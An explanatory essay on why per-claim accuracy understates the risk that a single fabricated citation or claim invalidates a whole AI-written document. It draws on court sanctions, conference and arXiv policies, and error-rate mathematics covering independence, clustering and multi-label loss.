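# Why average accuracy misleads when a single fabricated claim invalidates a whole output

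## When does one false claim spoil a whole document?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft court briefs, medical notes, scientific papers and consultants' reports. Most statements in these texts are true, but some are false, and a few refer to things that don't exist, such as a judgment no court gave or an article nobody wrote. These inventions are usually called hallucinations. Tests of factual accuracy commonly report the share of a system's statements that are true. That share is useful, but it can be a poor guide for someone about to sign a particular text and hand it to a judge.

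Suppose a lawyer asks a model for a brief, the written argument that one side of a lawsuit files with the court. The brief cites ten earlier cases. Nine exist and support the points they are cited for. The model made up the tenth, *Harlow v. Pine County*.

Here, a *document* is any whole output that its user judges as one unit, such as the brief, a chatbot's answer, a discharge note or a two-hundred-page report. A *claim* is one statement that a reader can check as true or false by itself. Each citation in the brief is a claim. A real brief makes many other claims, but this example counts only the ten citations. A *fabricated claim*, such as *Harlow*, has no basis in any source.

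Fabrication is only one kind of false claim. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) distinguishes between a case that does not exist, a real case that does not support the point, a real case that a later court has set aside, and a weak argument that hurts the client. Citing either of the first two makes a false claim, and so does presenting an overturned case as good law. A weak argument may lose the lawsuit without containing a false claim.

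The *claim error rate* is the share of all claims that are false, here one in ten. Average accuracy is one minus that rate, or 90%. The *document failure rate* is the share of documents that contain at least one false claim, or at least one of a stated severity. Suppose the lawyer's office files four more briefs of ten citations each, all of them accurate. Across the five briefs, the claim error rate is 1 in 50, so the citations are 98% accurate. But one brief in five cites a case that does not exist, so the document failure rate is 20%. The gap between the two rates generally widens as documents get longer.

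A *clean document* contains no false claims. All-or-nothing scoring gives a clean document 1 and every other document 0, however good the rest of it is. Whether such harsh scoring is fair depends on how the document is used. Courts and scientific publishers have recently had to decide this question many times.

### What courts have done

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that, with a few exceptions, found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the count had reached 2,334 by late November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third.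 Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and does not think that hallucinations are a major problem for the courts. The database is not enough to settle whether he is right, because it covers only failed documents and nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write.

False citations ended a New York trademark suit for one defendant, Affable Avenue. In June 2025 its lawyer filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. Another defendant's lawyer also found eight real cases that did not contain the words quoted from them. The brief was 77% accurate if we count only whether its cases existed. At a hearing, Judge Katherine Polk Failla said that one-quarter of the cases were hallucinations, and Affable's lawyer corrected the figure to 14 out of 60. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Failla accepted the correction but replied that "it is 14 fake cases too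 many". In February 2026 she struck the brief from the record and entered default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its arguments.

The default rested on more than the 14 cases. When ordered to explain them, the lawyer filed a response with a quotation that does not appear in the decision it cited, and then a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case. Failla weighed five factors: bad faith, harm to others, a pattern of misconduct, failure to correct it, and the likelihood of more. According to Failla, the pattern was a significant reason for the default. The two later documents contained very few false citations, but they came after a warning. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* evidently covers the same case, reporting that in October 2026 the judge ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem.

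In Delaware's Court of Chancery, by contrast, false claims spoiled a brief but the side that filed it still won. The plaintiffs' lawyers had used an AI tool to revise the brief and had not checked the result, which contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The judge, Lori Will, does not give a total. Will (2026) writes in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* that their corrected version removed the quotation marks from the false statements of law but kept the statements. Will had already decided the underlying dispute in the plaintiffs' favour and dealt with the brief separately. The court fined the lawyer $2,500 and the firm nothing, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, dates the penalty to 13 November 2026.

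Charlotin's entries from April and May 2026 show how loosely the number of false items and the fate of the document hang together.

| Case | Who relied on the false items | False items | What the court or tribunal did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller v. Hyde School (Maine) | Lawyer | 1 invented case, 1 false quotation, 1 misrepresented case | Struck the brief |
| ARIH Québec v. Santé Québec (Canada) | Arbitrator | 4 invented cases, 1 invented legal commentary | Annulled the arbitrator's award |
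| Payne v. The State (Georgia) | Prosecutor and judge | 2 invented cases, 2 misrepresented cases | Vacated the trial court's order and sent the case back |
| Trejo v. Hernandez (Maryland) | Lawyer | 3 invented cases | Struck part of the brief |
| Margolles v. The Owners (Canada) | Person without a lawyer | 1 invented case | Ignored the argument |
| Akins v. Ratliff (North Carolina) | Person without a lawyer | 9 invented cases | Gave a warning |

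A filing with nine fabrications drew a warning, while a brief with three false items failed because of them. This is plainly due in part to who filed the document, since judges expect more of lawyers than of people who represent themselves. Conduct afterwards also matters. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware declined to sanction a lawyer because he had quickly disclosed his AI errors and taken full responsibility. So courts treat a single false citation as a serious fault, but they don't automatically reject the whole filing, and often remove the bad part and keep the rest.

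### What publishers have done

Scientific publishers have come closer to a strict rule that one fabrication invalidates a whole document. During final checks for its 2026 conference on language technology, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) found more than 100 accepted papers that cited literature that does not exist. After human experts confirmed each flagged reference, the programme chairs rejected all of these papers, though peer reviewers had approved them and some authors had probably booked their travel. The chairs set no minimum number of false references in their statement, and they argue that a fabricated citation compromises "the integrity of the entire document". The authors may resubmit through the normal process.

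The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, were more lenient. GPTZero, which makes a tool for finding invented citations, examined 4,841 papers accepted in 2025. It confirmed at least 100 invented citations in 51 of them, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, gives the number of papers as 53. About 1% of the papers had invented citations. Assuming 40 references per paper, only about one reference in 1,900 was invented. The NeurIPS board told Goldman that the content of such papers is "not necessarily invalidated". For instance, an author might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference.

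arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, punishes the author as well as the paper. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced in May 2026 that authors who post unchecked AI output face a one-year ban. After that they may post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted. Hallucinated references are among the examples of sufficient evidence. Dietterich made the announcement on X and not on a formal arXiv page, as Tay points out, but arXiv's scientific director has since described the same threshold to CERN Courier (2026).

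### Four reasons why one error can count for the whole

Judges and editors tend not to separate their reasons for rejecting a whole document over one false claim. There are at least four (dependence, direct harm, lost trust and an explicit rule), and they do not always apply together.

Sometimes other claims depend on the false one. If *Harlow* is the only authority for the proposition that the court may hear the case at all, the nine sound citations have nothing left to support. If *Harlow* is the third of three cases for a minor point, the brief survives without it. When dependence is the problem, the error invalidates only what rests on it, which may be the whole document or one footnote. Several courts have struck only the affected parts. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal brief and struck them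 together with the arguments attached to them, as Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports. The lawyer denied that AI had written the passage, and the court did so without determining where the citations came from.

A false claim can also do harm by itself, even when nothing else in the document depends on it. Suppose a discharge note has a hundred correct entries and one wrong one, which lists a weekly dose of the drug methotrexate as a daily dose. The patient may die of that error even though the other entries are correct. Invented references do smaller damage of the same kind. Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, describes a friend who gave a model a complete and correct list of citations to reformat before a deadline. The model added a paper that does not exist and named the friend as its co-author, alongside some renowned researchers.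 Those researchers would have grounds to complain even if every other reference were perfect. This reason applies only to grave errors, not to a wrong page number, so it requires some grading of severity.

A fabricated claim also undermines trust in the rest of the document. A reader who finds that *Harlow* does not exist has learned nothing directly about the other nine cases, but can no longer take them on faith and has to look up all nine. A free tool from Free Law Project, the non-profit Hicks writes for, makes it easy to find the case behind a citation, if there is one, but someone still has to read the case to see whether it supports the point. If the document was meant to save its reader this work, one fabrication can cancel the saving. Dietterich, quoted by 404 Media, said that where authors plainly did not check the model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

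An old legal maxim, *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus*, means "false in one thing, false in everything." American judges who still give it to juries generally say that jurors may, but need not, disbelieve the rest of a witness's testimony, and they commonly limit it to deliberate falsehoods about something that matters. These limits are sensible because people who lie or make a mistake on one point often tell the truth on others. Caution is even more warranted with a language model, which may make a false claim without intending anything.

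But the trust argument is stronger when it concerns the person who signed the brief. Anyone who had searched for *Harlow* would have found nothing, so its presence in the filed brief is strong evidence that nobody looked. The other nine citations may all be true, but readers can no longer rely on the signature as assurance of that. Two of the court cases support this. After the defendants in *Leiske* caught the first errors, they reported similar citation problems in the plaintiffs' other briefs. In *Flycatcher*, closer scrutiny of the lawyer's apology revealed the false quotation.

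People still disagree about how far one invented reference discredits the rest of a paper. The friend with the deadline started with correct citations, and the error entered at the last step. That shows a missing final check but very little about the paper's experiments, which is roughly the NeurIPS board's position. Jessica rejects it. She argues that references are evidence, so neither the number of invented ones nor the soundness of the rest should matter, and that nobody would excuse a few invented experimental results because most of the results were real. One reader of the post replied that many citations are a formality and that the seriousness of an invented one should depend on what it was meant to support. The reader has a point about how much a paper depends on a given citation and how much harm a false one does. Jessica has the stronger argument about trust, because an author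 who did not check the unimportant references has given no sign of checking the important ones. Whether the rest of such a paper is less accurate is a factual question, and the answer depends on whether false claims tend to occur in the same documents.

Finally, one false claim can spoil a document because a rule forbids it. In US federal courts, a lawyer who files a brief certifies under Rule 11 that its legal contentions have a basis in existing law. In 2023, in the first well-known case involving citations invented by ChatGPT, a New York judge held that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", and other judges have since repeated the line. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that one state's court rules now require filings to verify that the authorities they identify exist. Rules like these apply even if nothing depends on the false citation and it harms nobody. But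 Rule 11 requires only the signer's best knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. An invented case is evidence that the lawyer made no such inquiry, but a lawyer who checked properly and was still deceived has not broken the rule.

### Where the standard does not fit

Suppose the lawyer had asked for the same ten citations, including *Harlow*, as leads that might be worth reading before starting to write. The lawyer looks them up, finds nine, crosses out *Harlow* and has lost a minute. No argument depends on *Harlow* yet, it has harmed nobody, no one was going to rely on the list without checking it, and no rule forbids a bad lead. All-or-nothing scoring would absurdly give this list a zero. Average accuracy describes it rather well, because the list is worth about as much as the number of good leads in it.

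Brainstorming is the clearest example of a use in which one false claim does not spoil the whole document. Someone who asks for thirty possible explanations of a fall in sales expects most of them to be wrong and wants the two or three worth pursuing. A broad overview can also tolerate some errors if the reader plans to check whatever turns out to matter. Twenty pages with two slips serve a student new to company law better than three flawless pages that leave out most of the subject. A standard that allows no errors would push the writer, human or machine, towards the shorter version.

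The text is identical in the two uses of the ten citations, so the standard must depend on who will rely on the document, for what purpose, and who checks it first. Judges already reason this way. Both Failla and Will accept that lawyers may use AI in their work, but object to lawyers filing material they haven't verified. The strict standard can therefore replace the forgiving one when somebody signs a document, even if its text stays the same.

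That moment is easy to miss, which weakens any argument for leniency that relies on a reader to check. In each of the following cases, a draft that still needed checking went to the court as a finished brief. Affable's lawyer put his brief through three rounds of review by AI programs and never checked the citations himself. In *Leiske*, the lawyers attributed the failure to a paralegal's review. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a magistrate judge in a Delaware federal case fined two of three lawyers, and that the third said he had received the filing at the last minute.

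## How can a system that is 98% accurate fail a third of its documents?

The chance that a document contains no false claims depends on average accuracy, how many claims the document makes, and how false claims are spread among documents.

### If errors are independent

Call the claim error rate *p* and the number of claims in a document *n*. Suppose that every claim has the same chance *p* of being false, and that errors are independent, so that learning whether one claim is true gives no information about the others. One claim is then true with probability 1 − *p*, two are both true with probability (1 − *p*)², and all *n* are true with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That is the chance of a clean document, so:

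document failure rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A system with 98% average accuracy has a *p* of 2%. If each document contains 20 claims, the chance that a document has no false claims is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of the documents fail.

| Claim error rate | 10 claims | 50 claims | 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% of documents fail | 92% | more than 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

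The expected number of false claims in a document, *np*, is a rough guide to the failure rate. When *np* is well below 1, the failure rate is close to *np*. When *np* reaches 1, about 63% of long documents fail. At 98% accuracy, more than half of documents with 35 or more claims fail.

Small gains therefore matter a great deal when accuracy is already high. For documents of 50 claims, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% cuts the failure rate from 39% to 5%. A results table rounded to whole numbers would show the better system as 100% accurate, yet it would still fail 18% of its 200-claim reports.

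The formula also gives the highest claim error rate that keeps a share *c* of documents clean, which is 1 − *c*^(1/*n*). If 95% of documents must be clean and each contains 50 claims, at most about 0.1% of claims can be false, or one in 975. If each contains 200 claims, the limit is one in 3,900.

*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) applies the formula to industrial documents such as a bill of materials, the list of parts a product needs. If each of ten items has a 90% chance of being right, the whole list is right only about 35% of the time. The paper rightly calls the formula an "intuition pump", not a precise bound.

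The effect of length appears in real output. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial tasks, sorts the responses of one model, Kimi K3, into four groups by number of claims. The share of responses with at least one unconfirmed claim, meaning one that was hallucinated or that the graders could not verify, rises from 43% in the group with the fewest claims to 81% in the group with the most. The share of individual claims that are unconfirmed stays between 3.6% and 4.6%, so the long responses were about as reliable per claim as the short ones but had more chances to go wrong. The paper cautions that the association with length is not necessarily causal.

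Documents also differ in length, and putting their average length into the formula overstates the failure rate. Suppose half of a system's documents have 10 claims, half have 90, and each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong. About 10% of the short documents and 60% of the long ones fail, or 35% overall. The formula gives 39% for the average length of 50 claims.

### If errors are not independent

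Real errors are seldom independent, since one misread source can produce several false claims. But even without assuming independence, the claim error rate sets limits on the document failure rate.

If every document makes *n* claims, the share of false claims is zero in a clean document and between 1/*n* and 1 in a failed one, which has at least one false claim. The average of these shares over all documents is *p*, so *p* lies between the failure rate divided by *n* and the failure rate itself. The failure rate therefore lies between *p* and *np*, and can't exceed 1. At 98% accuracy and 20 claims per document, *p* is 0.02, and the failure rate can be anything from 2% to 40%.

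Two hypothetical systems each write 100 documents of 20 claims. Each makes 40 false claims in all, so each is 98% accurate. System A puts one false claim in each of 40 documents, while System B puts eight in each of five.

| How the 40 false claims fall | Failed documents | Clean documents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 in each of 2 documents (lowest possible failure rate) | 2 | 98 |
| System B: 8 in each of 5 documents | 5 | 95 |
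| Independent errors, on average | 33 | 67 |
| System A: 1 in each of 40 documents (highest possible failure rate) | 40 | 60 |

Although the two systems have the same average accuracy, a lawyer who will file whatever the system writes should much prefer B, unless its errors are far more serious. B's failures are probably also easier to notice, because a reader who spot-checks a few claims is likely to find one of eight false ones but miss a lone one. Someone who only looks up individual claims has no such reason to choose B.

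System A does worse than the independence formula predicts. The worst case is *np*. Real systems can have isolated errors like A's. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), one system hallucinated only 2.9% of its claims about European data protection law, but 30.8% of its answers contained a hallucination.

For a fixed claim error rate, clustering leaves more documents fully correct, because the same number of false claims falls in fewer documents. *Toward Epistemic Stability* warns of the opposite effect, that fully correct outputs can be rarer than the formula predicts when errors cluster, as when one wrong assumption sets off a cascade. A cascade does add false claims and so raises *p*, but it adds them to a document that the initial mistake had already spoiled.

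The lower limit, unlike the upper one, holds only if the documents are the same length. If every claim in a 200-claim report is false and nine 10-claim notes have no false claims, 69% of all claims are false but only 10% of the documents fail.

### When the two measures prefer different answers

The best content for a document can also depend on which measure is used. Suppose the evidence shows that exactly one of Ames, Boyd and Cole signed a letter, and that each is equally likely to be the signer. A report must state for each person whether they signed.

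Suppose exactly one of three people signed, and a report lists all three as not having signed. Two of its three claims are true whoever signed, but the report is never entirely correct because the third claim is always false.

Another report names Ames as the signer and clears the other two. Ames did sign a third of the time, and then all three claims are true. Otherwise the report is wrong about Ames and the real signer, and right only about the third person. Its expected accuracy is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/3, or about 56%. That is lower than the blanket denial's 67%, but this report is entirely correct a third of the time.

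Average accuracy thus favours a report that everyone knows is false before checking it. Adding suspects makes this worse. With a hundred, a report that says nobody signed is 99% accurate but never entirely correct, while one that names a single person is 98% accurate and entirely correct one time in a hundred. A sensible author would write that one of them signed and that the evidence does not show which. Neither score can credit that answer if the form requires a yes or no for each person.

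Machine learning researchers know this conflict from multi-label classification, in which a program decides which of several labels apply to an item, such as whether a photograph shows a beach, whether it shows a dog and whether it shows a sunset. In *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification*, Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues (2012) compare two ways to score such a program. *Hamming loss* is the fraction of labels it gets wrong. *Subset 0/1 loss* is 1 if it gets any label wrong and 0 otherwise. If each label is a claim and each item a document, the average Hamming loss is the claim error rate and the average subset 0/1 loss is the document failure rate. Dembczyński and colleagues also prove the limits *p* and *np* given above.

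To minimise Hamming loss, a program should choose the more probable value for each label separately. "Did not sign" is more probable for each of the three suspects, so the program gives the blanket denial. To minimise subset loss, it should choose the most probable combination of labels. The blanket denial has probability zero as a combination, so naming any one suspect is better.

Dembczyński and colleagues prove that the same answer is best under both losses if the labels are independent of each other given the evidence, or if one combination of labels has a probability of at least 50%. The two losses therefore don't conflict when the evidence clearly favours one complete account. The example of the three suspects meets neither condition, because if one suspect signed, the others did not, and no combination has a probability above one third.

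They also calculate how much worse the wrong strategy can do. A program that chooses label by label can lose almost, but never quite, 50 percentage points of its chance of getting every label right. A program that chooses the best whole combination can lose even more on the share of labels it gets right. With *n* labels, where *n* is more than 3, that loss can come arbitrarily close to (*n* − 2)/(*n* + 2), which is about 82 percentage points for 20 labels.

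Such a loss requires a contrived case, but one is easy to construct. Suppose there are twenty possible signers and 22 almost equally likely outcomes: nobody signed, everybody signed, or everybody signed except one person, who could be any of the twenty. If "nobody signed" is very slightly the most likely, all-or-nothing scoring selects it, even though it is entirely correct less than 5% of the time and only about 9% of its claims are true. "Everybody signed" is almost as likely to be entirely correct, and about 91% of its claims are true. Ignoring partial credit is foolish when no answer has much chance of being entirely correct.

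Among documents of equal length, a failure rate below 5% implies a claim error rate below 5%, because every false claim is in a document that has failed. *Multi-label classification* (2020) uses this fact to show that a guarantee on subset loss, the strict measure, is also a guarantee on Hamming loss, the lenient one. The reverse guarantee is weaker by a factor of *n*, the number of claims per document. If 20-claim documents have a claim error rate below 5%, their failure rate could still be anything below 100%.

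The choice of measure can determine which kind of language model looks more efficient. Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Masked diffusion models start with blanks and fill in several at each step, which should be faster. But they choose the tokens within a step independently, so each token may be plausible while the combination is impossible, like the denial of all three signatures.

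Feng, Geng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* that, for a simple class of artificial languages, the number of steps a diffusion model needs for near-optimal token-level error doesn't grow with the length of the text. To keep the share of whole sequences containing an error low, the number of steps sometimes has to grow in proportion to length, which removes the model's speed advantage. In their experiments, diffusion models needed about 64 steps to match the token-level score of an ordinary model and were 1.57 times as fast. Even with 2,048 steps, they still produced some sequences that the languages don't allow, while the ordinary models produced none. These are errors of form rather than false claims about the world, but they too can invalidate whole sequences when token-level accuracy is high.

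### Speech recognition and statistics

Developers of speech recognisers have long reported both kinds of rate. *Word error rate* is the number of words the machine replaced, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. *Sentence error rate* is the share of sentences with at least one such error. The published results for *English Espnet speech recognition model trained on librispeech* (2024) cover 2,703 sentences averaging 20 words, with a word error rate of 3.6% and a sentence error rate of 37.4%. If errors were independent, about 52% of 20-word sentences would contain at least one at that word error rate. Unequal sentence lengths explain some of the difference, and errors that cluster in difficult sentences probably explain much of the rest.

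Speech recognisers traditionally chose the most probable whole sentence, which minimises sentence error. Mangu, Brill and Stolcke, in *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, point out that this does not minimise word error, the measure the field commonly used. In their example, a recogniser has ten possible transcripts of a short remark. "I do inside" is the most probable, at 16%, while "by doing fine" has only 11%. But "doing" and "fine" also appear in other candidates, so each word is fairly probable on its own. The expected number of correct words is therefore 1.22 for "by doing fine" and only 0.79 for "I do inside". The speaker had in fact said "I'm doing fine", so "I do inside" got every word wrong and "by doing fine" got two right.

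When Mangu and colleagues changed their recogniser to choose words in this way, its word error rate on recorded telephone conversations fell from 38.5% to 37.3%, but its sentence error rate rose from 65.3% to 65.8%. The rise is slight, but it is in the direction the theory predicts. Mangu and colleagues consider word error the more relevant measure for many applications because it gives credit for the correct parts of a sentence. That is more reasonable for someone searching a recording for a topic than for someone dictating the dose of a drug.

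Statisticians face the same choice when they test many hypotheses at once. A medical trial might compare two treatments on fifteen outcomes and announce a discovery wherever the difference is large enough. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability that at least one announced discovery is false. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) propose an alternative in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*. Their *false discovery rate* is the expected share of announced discoveries that are false. If the list of discoveries is a document, the family-wise rate is the probability that the document fails, and the false discovery rate is the expected share of its claims that are false. The false discovery rate never exceeds the family-wise rate.

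The Bonferroni method controls the family-wise rate by dividing the tolerable risk by the number of tests. To keep the risk of any false alarm across 50 tests at or below 5%, each test may have a false-alarm risk of at most 0.1%. The method relies on the upper limit *np*, which holds whether or not the tests are independent. The same limit applies to documents. If at most 0.1% of claims are false, at most 5% of 50-claim documents fail, however the errors are distributed.

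Benjamini and Hochberg also explain when to use each rate, and their answer resembles what courts and publishers have worked out case by case. The family-wise rate matters when one wrong inference is likely to make the overall conclusion wrong. In their example, several new treatments are compared with a standard one, and doctors will adopt only one of those that seem better. When many outcomes together support one conclusion, a few false discoveries need not overturn it. In screening chemicals for possible drugs, false leads are tolerable as long as they don't overburden the next round of tests. The same applies to the list of ten cases that a lawyer wants only as leads.

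The strict standard can exclude important findings, as Benjamini and Hochberg show with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. One of the trial's fifteen comparisons concerned deaths in hospital. It had a p-value of 0.0095, meaning that a difference at least that large would arise less than 1% of the time if the treatments were equally good. The Bonferroni method requires a p-value below 0.05/15, or 0.0033. Three findings pass, one about allergic reactions and two about bleeding, but the one about deaths does not. Under Benjamini and Hochberg's method, the threshold loosens as the list of discoveries grows. The reduction in deaths has the fourth-smallest p-value, so its threshold is 4 × 0.05/15, or 0.013, and it passes. Similarly, a writer who must avoid every false claim may have to leave out the most important true claim.

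### The preface paradox

Philosophers have studied the gap between the reliability of individual claims and that of a whole document as a puzzle about belief. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) considers an author who accepts responsibility in the preface for the book's remaining errors. The author believes every statement in the book, but also has good reason to believe that at least one is false, because readers have found mistakes in the author's earlier books. Each belief seems rational, yet they cannot all be true.

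Makinson's example is Raymond Wilder's 1952 mathematics textbook, whose preface acknowledges errors in the book. The 1982 reprint has three pages of corrections, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*.

The independence formula largely explains the paradox. If a book makes 1,000 independent statements and each is 99.9% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only 37%. The author can therefore be almost sure of each statement and still think the book probably contains a mistake. These beliefs are consistent if belief comes in degrees. The paradox arises when we treat "almost sure" as plain belief and require anyone who believes two things separately to believe them both together. Applied repeatedly, that rule turns 1,000 reasonable beliefs into the unreasonable belief that the book has no mistakes.

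Henry Kyburg had challenged this step in 1961 with a lottery of 100 tickets and one winner. If a 99% probability is enough for belief, a person may believe of each ticket that it will lose, while knowing that one will win. As with the hundred suspects, 99% of the statements are true, but the whole is certainly false. Kyburg concluded that one may rationally believe each statement without believing them all together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty that paradoxes make people revise their beliefs precisely because beliefs that can't all be true seem intolerable. Kyburg might answer that such a conflict is tolerable when spread over many beliefs, but not when confined to a few.

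Makinson's first, tentative solution is that the example shows that each of the author's beliefs is rational, but not that the set of them is. He admits the unwelcome consequence that an author who wants a rational set of beliefs must change some of them. Decades later, Makinson's *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012) treats joining uncertain conclusions as an unreliable rule that can be partly saved as a "lossy" one.

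If each of *n* claims has a chance *p* of being false, the probability that all of them are true is at least 1 − *np*, whether or not the errors are independent. For ten claims that are each 99.9% certain, that minimum is 99%. For a thousand such claims it is zero, so the formula no longer guarantees anything.

A lawyer with a brief of 50 citations, each 99% likely to be right, is in Wilder's position. The lawyer can reasonably trust any one citation but can't reasonably be confident that all 50 are right, because if the errors are independent, there is a 39% chance that at least one is wrong.

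## Do false claims cluster in the same documents?

The lawyer's risk is 39% if errors are independent. If false citations tend to appear in the same documents, the risk is lower, but a reader who finds one has more reason to suspect the rest. Errors may cluster because of difficulty, propagation or exhaustion.

*Difficulty* varies between documents. A model asked for the life of an obscure nineteenth-century judge has little information to use, and may make up most of the text if its search for sources fails. *Propagation* means that one error leads to another. A model that puts the judge on the wrong court may then invent colleagues and rulings to match. *Exhaustion* happens when the model runs out of facts it can state reliably, so a long biography of the judge may be accurate on the first page but mostly guesswork by the fifth.

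Difficulty and propagation both concentrate false claims in some documents, but exhaustion doesn't have to. If the risk of a false claim rises steadily from 1% to 3% over every 20-claim document, about 67% of documents contain no false claims, the same as if the risk were 2% throughout. Exhaustion still makes long documents worse than the error rate of short ones would suggest.

### A model of clustering

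The *beta-binomial model* represents difficulty by giving each document its own error rate, *q*. These rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Given *q*, each of the document's *n* claims is false with probability *q*, independently of the others. Two formulas connect α and β to the average error rate and the amount of clustering:

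claim error rate *p* = α / (α + β)

intraclass correlation ρ = 1 / (α + β + 1)

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between any two claims in the same document. It is 0 when every document has the same error rate, in which case the independence formula applies, and 1 when every document is either entirely true or entirely false. If one claim in a document is false, any other claim in it is false with probability *p* + ρ(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average error rate. If *p* is 2% and ρ is 0.1, that probability is about 12%, roughly six times the average.

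The share of clean documents is the chance that the first claim is true, times the chance that the next is true if the first was, and so on:

share of clean documents = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + *n* − 1)/(α + β + *n* − 1)

For a *p* of 2% and a correlation of 0.1, α is 0.18 and β is 8.82. The first factor is 8.82/9, or 98%. The factors then rise to 27.82/28, or 99.4%, for the twentieth claim, because each true claim makes it more likely that the document has a low error rate. The product of all twenty is about 80%, compared with 67% if errors were independent.

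| Intraclass correlation | Clean documents of 20 claims | Clean documents of 200 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 69% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 56% |
| 0.3 | 89% | 80% |

Average accuracy is 98% in every row. Clustering matters most for long documents, almost all of which would contain an error if errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.1, nearly half of documents have an error rate below 0.1%, while about one in eighteen has a rate above 10%.

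Two systems with the same average error rate and correlation can still have different failure rates. Suppose 17% of documents have an error rate of 12% and the rest never contain an error. The average and the correlation are about the same as before, but 84% of 20-claim documents are clean instead of 80%. The model also doesn't account for the order of claims, so it can't represent propagation or exhaustion. Nor can it represent errors spread more evenly than chance, as System A's were.

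Clustering also makes tests less informative than they look. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the beta-binomial model to a different problem, in which an AI rates the same item several times. It uses a standard correction from survey statistics, the *design effect*, which is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. For 20 claims per document (*n*) and a correlation of 0.1 (ρ), the design effect is 2.9. Checking 20 claims in each of 100 documents, or 2,000 claims in total, therefore estimates average accuracy only about as precisely as checking one claim in each of 690 documents.

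Chip makers have long used similar arithmetic to calculate *yield*, the share of dies that work. A die is the piece of silicon that becomes one chip, and a single defect can ruin it. If defects fall independently, with an average of *m* per die, the yield is e^(−*m*). Real defects tend to cluster, so engineers often use the negative binomial model, in which the yield is (1 + *m*/*a*)^(−*a*) and a smaller *a* means more clustering. At an average of one defect per die, the yield is 37% if defects are independent and 44% if *a* is 2. Clustering raises the yield because more of the defects land on dies that are already ruined.

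### Why longer texts can be less accurate

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested whether length itself changes the claim error rate. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, at lengths from 100 to 500 words. They then checked the claims with an automatic grader.

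The accuracy of the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the descriptions it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The longer biographies made more claims, and each claim was more likely to be false. In Kimi K3's financial responses in *AgenticFinBench*, claims were not more likely to be false when the response was longer, but the model was not told to write about the same subject at different lengths.

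Zhao and colleagues ran further tests on the biographies to find out why accuracy fell. One possibility was that the model writes less accurately after a long stretch of text. To test this, they had it write 200 words on a person's career after a section on the person's early life, and varied the length of the early-life section. The career section was about 92.5% accurate when the early-life section was 100 words long and 92.3% when it was 400, so the extra text barely reduced accuracy.

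Zhao and colleagues tested exhaustion by asking for 400 words on a single topic, such as a person's career, or for 200 words on each of two topics. They then combined the results so that both conditions covered the same topics in equal amounts. Accuracy was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher when the model changed topic halfway. For early life and career, for example, it rose from 86.0% to 88.3%. They conclude that exhaustion is the main reason why longer responses are less accurate. The evidence is convincing for GPT-4o writing from memory, because the total length was the same in both conditions, but they tested no other model.

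Exhausted knowledge can't be the whole explanation when the model is given the source text. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had several models summarise long documents and scored how well the source supported each part of the summary. With Wikipedia texts of about 8,000 tokens, the score for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of the summary to 0.61 in the last. Scores for human-written summaries of news stories dipped in the middle but recovered. Yang and colleagues suggest that Llama's attention shifted from the source to its own text as the summary grew. Another small model, Mistral 7B, showed no consistent decline.

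### Differences between whole documents

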